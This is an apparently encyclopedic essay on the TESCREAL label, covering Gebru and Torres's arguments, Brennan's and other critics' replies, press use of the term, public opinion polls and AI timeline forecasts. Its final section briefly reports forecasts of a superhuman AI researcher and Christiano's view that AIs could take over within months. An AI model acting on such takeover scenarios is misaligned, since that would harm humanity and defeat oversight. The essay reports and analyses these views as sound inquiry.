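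A system with a defined task can still be unsafe. Silva and Oduro mention a health algorithm, already in use, that referred too few Black patients for care. But because the algorithm had only one task, researchers could measure how well it performed for different groups, which is the kind of check Gebru and Torres want.

The paper also discusses the AGI race's current harms at greater length than the essay does. Workers in Kenya earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters. Investors walked away from Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although large models performed poorly in those languages at the time. Gebru and Torres accuse companies of using talk of safety first to attract money for AGI and then to divert attention from such harms.

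"The TESCREAL Bundle," a 2024 paper by Timnit Gebru and Torres, adds funding figures to the argument that the ideology caused the AI race. Torres's essay had mostly cited people's enthusiasm for the ideology. Peter Thiel gave Yudkowsky's institute more than $1.6 million. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, raised $704 million within a year of its founding, and $500 million of that came from Bankman-Fried's firms. One effective altruist supplied about seventy per cent of the company's early capital, which is much better evidence than expressions of enthusiasm. But these figures only cover early funding, and Microsoft's investment in OpenAI reached a reported $10 billion in 2023, about fourteen times what Anthropic raised in its first year.

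Gebru and Torres are also more careful than the essay about attributing these ideologies to individuals. They say the ideologies drive the AGI race even though many people working on AGI do not hold them.

### Who used the label, and for what

In an attack on the concept, Brennan wrote that it was "beginning to go mainstream". The people who took it up meant different things by it.

In December 2023, the novelist Charles Stross complained in Scientific American's *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction* that tech billionaires had mistaken dystopian novels for instruction manuals. A blog post, *…ever wonder why the 21st century feels like we're living*, reproduces part of a related speech in which Stross calls TESCREAL a political ideology common among Silicon Valley billionaires "of a certain age". He traces it to an uncritical reading of bad science fiction, whereas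 Gebru and Torres trace it to eugenics.

A month later the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman used the label in Prospect to describe the quarrel between doomers and accelerationists. He complained that their argument overshadows more important ones. In a passage that DAIR reproduces, he wrote that people would pay more attention to whom AI systems include and exclude if the conversation centered on justice and representation.

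Both articles appeared before the First Monday paper, so unless Stross and Zuckerman had seen a draft, they must have got the word from Torres's journalism, from talks and social media, or from other press coverage. The Truthdig essay was the obvious place to look it up, and the Center for Genetics and Society, which follows the politics of human genetic technology, reposted its opening. But the essay did not start the word's spread, as Torres acknowledges in its first lines. It contributed an emphasis on TESCREAL as the common origin of AI's boosters and its doomers, and the press has since used the label mainly in that way.

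Scholars tend to cite the TESCREAL paper. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, mention it in passing among works that question the motives and incentives behind AGI. Their argument is close to the paper's argument about unscoped systems. They use the term "generality debt" for what builds up when researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for, which takes more work to fix later. They recommend many specific goals in place of a single vague one. Neither the argument nor the recommendation depends on the TESCREAL bundle. The agreement is less independent than it looks, because Metcalf, one of the sixteen co-authors, co-edited the special issue in which the TESCREAL paper appeared.

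Other scholars described a similar cluster of ideas under a different name. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) connects e/acc, transhumanism and longtermism to the belief that technology is better than every other way of solving problems. In its account, longtermism can lead people to criticise AI as an existential risk or to treat AGI as necessary for humanity's future. This is close to Torres's point that AI doom and AI utopia share an ideology.

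Unlike the others, Silva and Oduro use the TESCREAL label to explain a measurement. They used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. AI safety grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the papers and overtook AI ethics. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro say this is no accident, and cite the First Monday paper, not the Truthdig essay, for the claim that the safety movement has roots in eugenics.

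Part of the gap follows from how they sorted the papers. They defined safety research as work on misalignment, misuse and catastrophe in highly capable systems, and counted most studies of social bias in language models as ethics. They acknowledge this, explain that they took the definition from the companies' own frameworks, and add three measures that do not depend on it. But the count can only show what safety researchers leave out, not why. A division of labour between the two fields could produce much the same numbers as ideas inherited from Galton.

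### Torres's position in 2026

In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco before sunrise. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old suspect outside OpenAI's offices, and prosecutors charged him with 13 felonies, including attempted murder. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. In a January podcast interview, he had called himself an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky's influence. Yudkowsky denounced the attack and said that "only law can prevent extinction". Andreessen blamed the preachers of an "apocalypse cult" and posted a picture of Charles Manson.

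Torres told Religion News Service in May that the hostility was a family dispute among people "who share most everything else". Torres again described TESCREAL as a secular religion, large enough to contain a "clash of eschatologies", or rival accounts of how the world ends. Torres likens the singularity to the Rapture and the AI apocalypse to the Last Judgement. They grew up in an evangelical church and have said that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole" when they left it. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard whose book *Tech Agnostic* (2024) covers the same ideologies, compares the quarrel to skirmishes between denominations and thinks this religion is more influential than most others. By then the label had also appeared in the documentary *Ghost in the Machine*.

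The attack itself fits poorly with the claim that AI doom and AI utopia belong to one ideological family. According to the press reports, the suspect feared that AI would cause human extinction, but the reports mention no hope of immortality or of settling the galaxy. If the reports are right, he believed in the doom without the utopia, and people can evidently do that without belonging to the family at all.

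Torres was also preparing an entry on TESCREAL for the Oxford Research Encyclopedia, still forthcoming in May, that links the bundle to all the leading AI companies. Its evidence for OpenAI includes Altman's remark that humans will be the first species "to design our own descendants". Torres calls Anthropic "essentially an EA company". Many of its founders had ties to Effective Altruism. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025. These close ties do not show how far Effective Altruism determines what the company does.

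Torres has come to draw less of a distinction between e/acc and longtermism. In 2023 they still listed as a difference whether the goal is energy or value. In the 2026 interview they described the difference as mainly one of timing, because many effective altruists think society is not yet ready for superintelligence, while accelerationists think it is. Torres said both groups want a civilisation that spans many galaxies.

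Torres now expects extinction if anyone tries to carry out the TESCREAL programme. They told Religion News Service that even in the best outcome of the AGI race, our species is "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". Yudkowsky also thinks that building AGI under present conditions would kill everyone. But he would welcome an AI that worked as intended and let people live on as posthumans, whereas Torres would consider that another way for humanity to die out.

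## Replies from effective altruists, rationalists and other critics

In June 2024 Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer and activist in the San Francisco Bay Area, answered Torres at length in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to Effective Altruism. The article is hostile, but Brennan grants much of what Torres had said about Yudkowsky and Andreessen. The two men want opposite things done about AI, but according to Brennan their disagreement rests on shared assumptions. Both think that there is nothing special about human minds, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to determine its course, and that intelligences descended from ours can and should spread across the stars.

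Brennan compares this to American politics. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats, who seem to agree on little, both want citizens to choose their leaders by voting, criticise them freely and live under the same laws. Anyone explaining the country to the peasant would call this "liberal democracy". The TESCREAL label can similarly help an outsider who comes across Yudkowsky's or Andreessen's writing and has never heard of transhumanism.

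This comes close to Torres's claim that the two camps share an ideal. But it doesn't support the claim that the ideal caused the AI race, just as two parties' shared belief in liberal democracy doesn't explain why one of them cut taxes.

### Premises and believers

Brennan mainly objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. Brennan writes that it is not uncommon for effective altruists to worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or Extropianism, and that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these ideas.

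Torres answered this in an FAQ they posted at about the same time. They denied ever claiming that everyone who identifies with one or more of the letters is a TESCREAList, and said that effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare are not. That answer works for someone who only donates to buy malaria nets, but it is harder to reconcile with the looser of the Truthdig essay's two definitions, under which a link to any two of the movements is enough. By that definition, an effective altruist who is also a regular on LessWrong is a TESCREAList, even if they have no interest in AGI.

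The complaint also comes from people whom the label does not cover. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, draw on feminist scholarship and want democratic control over what AI becomes, so their views are much closer to Gebru's than to Yudkowsky's. They warn that critics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. They point to the variety of things people mean by human-level AI. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine goes into an average American home and makes coffee, while Suleyman and Bhaskar proposed one in which a machine turns $100,000 into $1 million over several months. A machine could pass either test and fail the other. Gebru and Torres use the same confusion over definitions to argue that AGI is unsafe, but it also counts against their picture of a movement with a single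 goal.

Asked about the term TESCREAL in a December 2024 podcast episode, *The deep lore of Lighthaven with Oliver Habryka TBC episode*, Oliver Habryka, who revived LessWrong in 2017, joked that he had never met a cosmist, though apparently he was great friends with them. Torres and Gebru apply the name to Goertzel's programme. Brennan calls cosmism a near-synonym for Extropianism and points out that without the C, the letters can be rearranged to spell REALEST. The joke works partly because people can want uploaded minds and space settlement without calling themselves cosmists.

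Habryka also said that there is "a meaningful thing here" and that he understands why people want a word for it. His own phrase for the people around him lists rationalists, effective altruists, AI safety and existential risk. He won't use TESCREAL because he thinks it was coined to ridicule particular groups, and he compared adopting it to accepting the name "baby killers". His list includes the last three movements in the acronym, if existential risk stands for longtermism, and leaves out the four older ones. So he recognises the social group that Torres describes, but doesn't describe it by its transhumanist ancestry.

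### Thought experiments and what people do

Much of Torres's case that the ideology is dangerous depends on thought experiments. Besides Bostrom's calculations about tiny reductions in risk, Torres cites Yudkowsky's argument that it would be better to torture one person than to let a vast number of people, more than there are atoms in the universe, each get a speck of dust in the eye. Brennan replies that academic ethics is full of such cases. Philosophers ask whether to save one child or ten embryos from a burning building, and defend both answers, to find where intuitions conflict with stated principles. Most of them then ignore the results in their own lives, as Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel have shown in studies of ethicists' behavior.

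Brennan concedes that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual because they do act on some of these conclusions, "and there, of course, comes the danger". Their safeguard is what they call getting off the crazy train. Human reason is fallible, so someone whose argument ends in genocide should conclude that the argument is probably wrong. Longtermist philosophers also look for ways to avoid the conclusion that a minute chance of an enormous benefit outweighs everything else, and Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas treat this problem as a paradox in one paper. But Brennan admits that nobody has a principled rule for where to get off, and that people in the movement become uncomfortable when asked how they chose. This safeguard is not very reassuring, because each person applies it by feel and some of them control billions of dollars.

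Brennan asks for evidence that anyone has taken these ideas to extremes, and says Torres mostly complains about fundraising, lobbying governments and giving advice on talking to journalists, which every social movement does. But Torres objects to what the reasoning "straightforwardly implies", so the objection doesn't depend on anyone having already done something extreme. Bankman-Fried is the hardest case for Brennan, who answers that effective altruists universally condemned his fraud and that any large movement contains some people who do evil. The condemnation shows that the movement disapproved, but not whether a habit of thinking in expected values made him more willing to gamble with other people's money. Ordinary overconfidence could also explain his willingness.

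### Future people and nuclear war

Brennan uses climate change to show that concern for future people is ordinary. Climate change mostly harms people who do not exist yet, but few would conclude that we may pollute as much as we like. Brennan acknowledges that Torres cares about future people too.

The example does not quite answer Torres's objection. People who lose their island to the sea a century from now will exist and suffer. The passage Brennan quotes from the Truthdig essay is about people who will never exist because humanity has died out, and whose absence longtermists count as a greater tragedy than eight billion deaths. A reader who thinks we owe a habitable planet to whoever comes after us, but not that we owe it to anyone to bring them into existence, could accept everything Brennan says about the climate and still side with Torres.

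Brennan also argues that longtermism changes priorities without replacing them. Open Philanthropy, for instance, supports charities for people alive now as well as work on the far future. In Brennan's analogy, once the low apples are picked from one tree, the next easy apple is probably on another, even if the first tree has the most apples. This describes effective altruists' behaviour well. But if a tiny reduction in risk were worth 10^30 lives, as Bostrom's figures imply, returns would have to fall by an absurd amount before malaria nets became the better purchase. The people who fund both must be discounting those figures heavily, so their conduct is evidence against Torres's account of them, but it does not defend the figures.

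Brennan says that Yudkowsky's reasoning about airstrikes is no different from how policymakers have approached nuclear war since 1945. NATO, for example, helped Ukraine although the war might raise the risk of a Russian first strike. The comparison is fair in that both accept some nuclear risk. But Yudkowsky went further when he wanted diplomats to rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and whether that is reasonable depends on whether he is right about AI. Brennan also notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research too, perhaps a permanent one, and asks how anyone could enforce it without some threat of military force, a question Torres does not answer when criticizing Yudkowsky.

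### The costs of Torres's own programme

In 2021 Torres wrote that if technology keeps developing at its current rate, a global catastrophe will almost certainly happen eventually. Their proposed remedy was "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". In another article they called for an end to economic growth and to attempts to "subjugate and control" nature.

Brennan takes Torres's wish to end the control of nature literally and describes what that would mean for people. For most of history only half of all children lived to 15, while 96 per cent do now. Premature babies and people on ventilators depend on control of nature, and Brennan takes a daily pill, at pennies a dose, for a disease that would otherwise make life unlivable. Many poor households still cook on stoves that fill the home with smoke, because nobody has designed a clean one that most of them want.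 Brennan argues that Torres is demanding larger sacrifices from living people than any longtermist has.

Brennan allows that Torres may have meant only that people should avoid unusually dangerous technologies, a view he calls wise and says Bostrom developed first. The First Monday paper, published two months before Brennan's article, supports this milder reading. It recommends building AI for defined tasks, which is hardly what Brennan calls "a complete rejection of technological progress". But Torres does make much stronger claims in the two articles Brennan quotes, and would have to withdraw or defend them.

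None of this is relevant to whether doomers and accelerationists share an ideology, since a critic with a bad programme can still describe other people correctly. Brennan's article also leaves out eugenics, the main focus of the First Monday paper.

### Andreessen and the internet

Two years later Brennan gave Religion News Service a different reason for rejecting the label, saying it feels dishonest to group Andreessen with their own community. Brennan said Andreessen expects AI to be "transformative the same way the internet was". Many people who work on AI safety expect it to be able to kill everyone, or else to take apart the asteroid belt and build a Dyson sphere, a structure around the sun, where people would live forever and lack nothing.

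This does not fit well with Brennan's 2024 concession that Andreessen assumes the future will get very strange very quickly, since the arrival of the internet was not strange in that sense. Andreessen's own words are consistent with both views, as he has written about AI in terms of both toasters and interstellar travel.

The two statements are compatible if the first is about what people hope for and the second about what they expect. Andreessen may want humanity's descendants to live among the stars and still think of AI as one more useful invention on the way. Brennan seems to see it this way, since they said in the same interview that many rationalists and effective altruists dislike Andreessen because "we have very similar views in a lot of ways", just as Lutherans most hate a different kind of Lutheran. On this reading, Andreessen shares the doomers' ideal but not their expectation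 of a godlike machine, so Verdon is a better example of an accelerationist who expects the same machine and trusts it.

Brennan also objected to Torres's description of transhumanists like Yudkowsky as favouring extinction, and called Yudkowsky one of the most "anti-death" people they had ever met. Brennan and Torres disagree here about what counts as survival. Brennan said that Torres may believe an uploaded mind with Brennan's memories and personality would not be Brennan, but resents the condescension that comes with that view.

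### Whether the fear needs the utopia

Yudkowsky's TIME article argued for fearing AI without appealing to a future in space, and a simple calculation that counts only people now alive can do the same. If there were a ten per cent chance that AI would kill all eight billion of them, the expected toll would be 800 million deaths, and a policy that cut the chance by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation. Brennan makes the same point from experience. The people who worry about AI generally expect it well before 2100, and Brennan knows of no significant number who have rearranged their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance because so many digital minds might one day exist.

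Torres is an example of someone who fears extinction and rejects the utopia. But Torres once belonged to these movements and might have picked up the fear there, so the general public is a better test. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), Our World in Data reported a Quinnipiac poll from September in which 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that 17 per cent expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next decade, while 42 per cent expect a negative one. If the two polls describe the same public, at least 56 per cent of Americans are worried about survival and don't expect AI to benefit the country, even if everyone in the 17 per cent is also worried.

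These polls are limited evidence against Torres. Being "somewhat concerned" is much weaker than predicting doom, and a doomer who wants humanity to settle space would also expect AI to do harm in the next ten years. The polls also don't show what people would want from AI if it were safe. Still, it seems unlikely that nearly three quarters of Americans got their concern from the Extropians. More familiar worries are common too. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 70 per cent thought advances in AI were likely to reduce the number of jobs.

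Torres's argument depends more on the claim about the movements' own members. If the beliefs come as a bundle, then among effective altruists, rationalists and AI researchers, the people most afraid of extinction should also be the keenest on posthumans and space settlement. A survey could test this by asking the same people about both. It would need to cover ordinary members as well as leaders. It would also need to include AI researchers outside both movements, to separate the effect of the ideology from the effect of knowing about AI. Torres relies instead on what prominent people have said, and Brennan on familiarity with the scene. The phrase "not uncommon" could mean five per cent of effective altruists or half of them.

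### Polemic and pedigree

Other critics have defended the vision itself. Stross had called TESCREAL a theological programme "meant to festoon its high priests with riches" in Scientific American. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, replied in January 2024 that billionaires who dream of a science-fiction future are a good thing, and that the ones Stross attacked had done a great deal to advance society. Pethokoukis therefore objects much more to Torres's judgement of the ideal than to the claim that powerful people hold it.

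Seth Lazar, a philosopher of machine intelligence at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and leaves out strands in the history of AI that don't fit it. He said it had attracted little serious intellectual engagement because Gebru and Torres use social media to attack anyone who disagrees. Torres replied that the concept is new and increasingly used, that polemic is "in the eye of the beholder", and that people have good reason to be "a bit upset" about a movement so dangerous, powerful and often racist. Torres has also received death threats, which Brennan condemns.

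The reply addresses Lazar's complaint about tone but not the one about history, which has some merit. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note, AI researchers have treated human-level intelligence as their field's guiding goal since at least 1955, when a group of them proposed the Dartmouth conference. That was more than thirty years before organised transhumanism, so the ideology did not invent the goal, though its adherents may have revived it and found money for it.

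One post on the Effective Altruism Forum traces the intellectual history of TESCREAL's critics in turn. It groups their ideas under the acronym R9PRESENTATIONALism, in which the 9 stands for nine words beginning with P, and traces them to Catholic and royalist Anglican polemics against Calvinism. The first commenter asked whether the post was satire, but its author meant the history seriously. Whether or not the history is accurate, it doesn't show whether Gebru is right about biased algorithms.

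### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

The same applies to predictions about AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean AI so capable that an AI company would rather rely on it with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without it. The forecasters belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and an idea like theirs would have fit in on the Extropian mailing list.

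Lifland and colleagues based the new date on an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold (2 to the power of 0.8), which put actual progress five months ahead of their scenario. The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 at the top. A sceptic can dispute the estimate, the 80 per cent or the step from a faster pace to a date, but the fact that singularitarians had the idea first does not change any of these numbers.

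A belief's origin matters if people would hold the belief whatever the evidence, because their holding it then gives no one else a reason to. The forecasters' record offers a way to check for this. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures of AI had advanced at only about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to roughly 75 per cent. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had admitted "huge weaknesses" in their original method and added other methods, such as measuring how much AI speeds up programmers. Their background did not change, so it cannot explain why the dates moved.

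A shared outlook might explain more about what they expect to happen afterwards. The November forecast concerns when AI will take over AI research, and measuring the speed of progress cannot show whether the resulting systems would turn on people. Opinion on that varies widely, even among those who accept that progress is fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause. His survey of reactions also has a section on the many sceptics. A shared outlook can influence judgement more where there is less to measure, and outsiders are right to ask for the argument instead of trusting the people who make it. They would need an equally good argument before concluding that such systems are safe.
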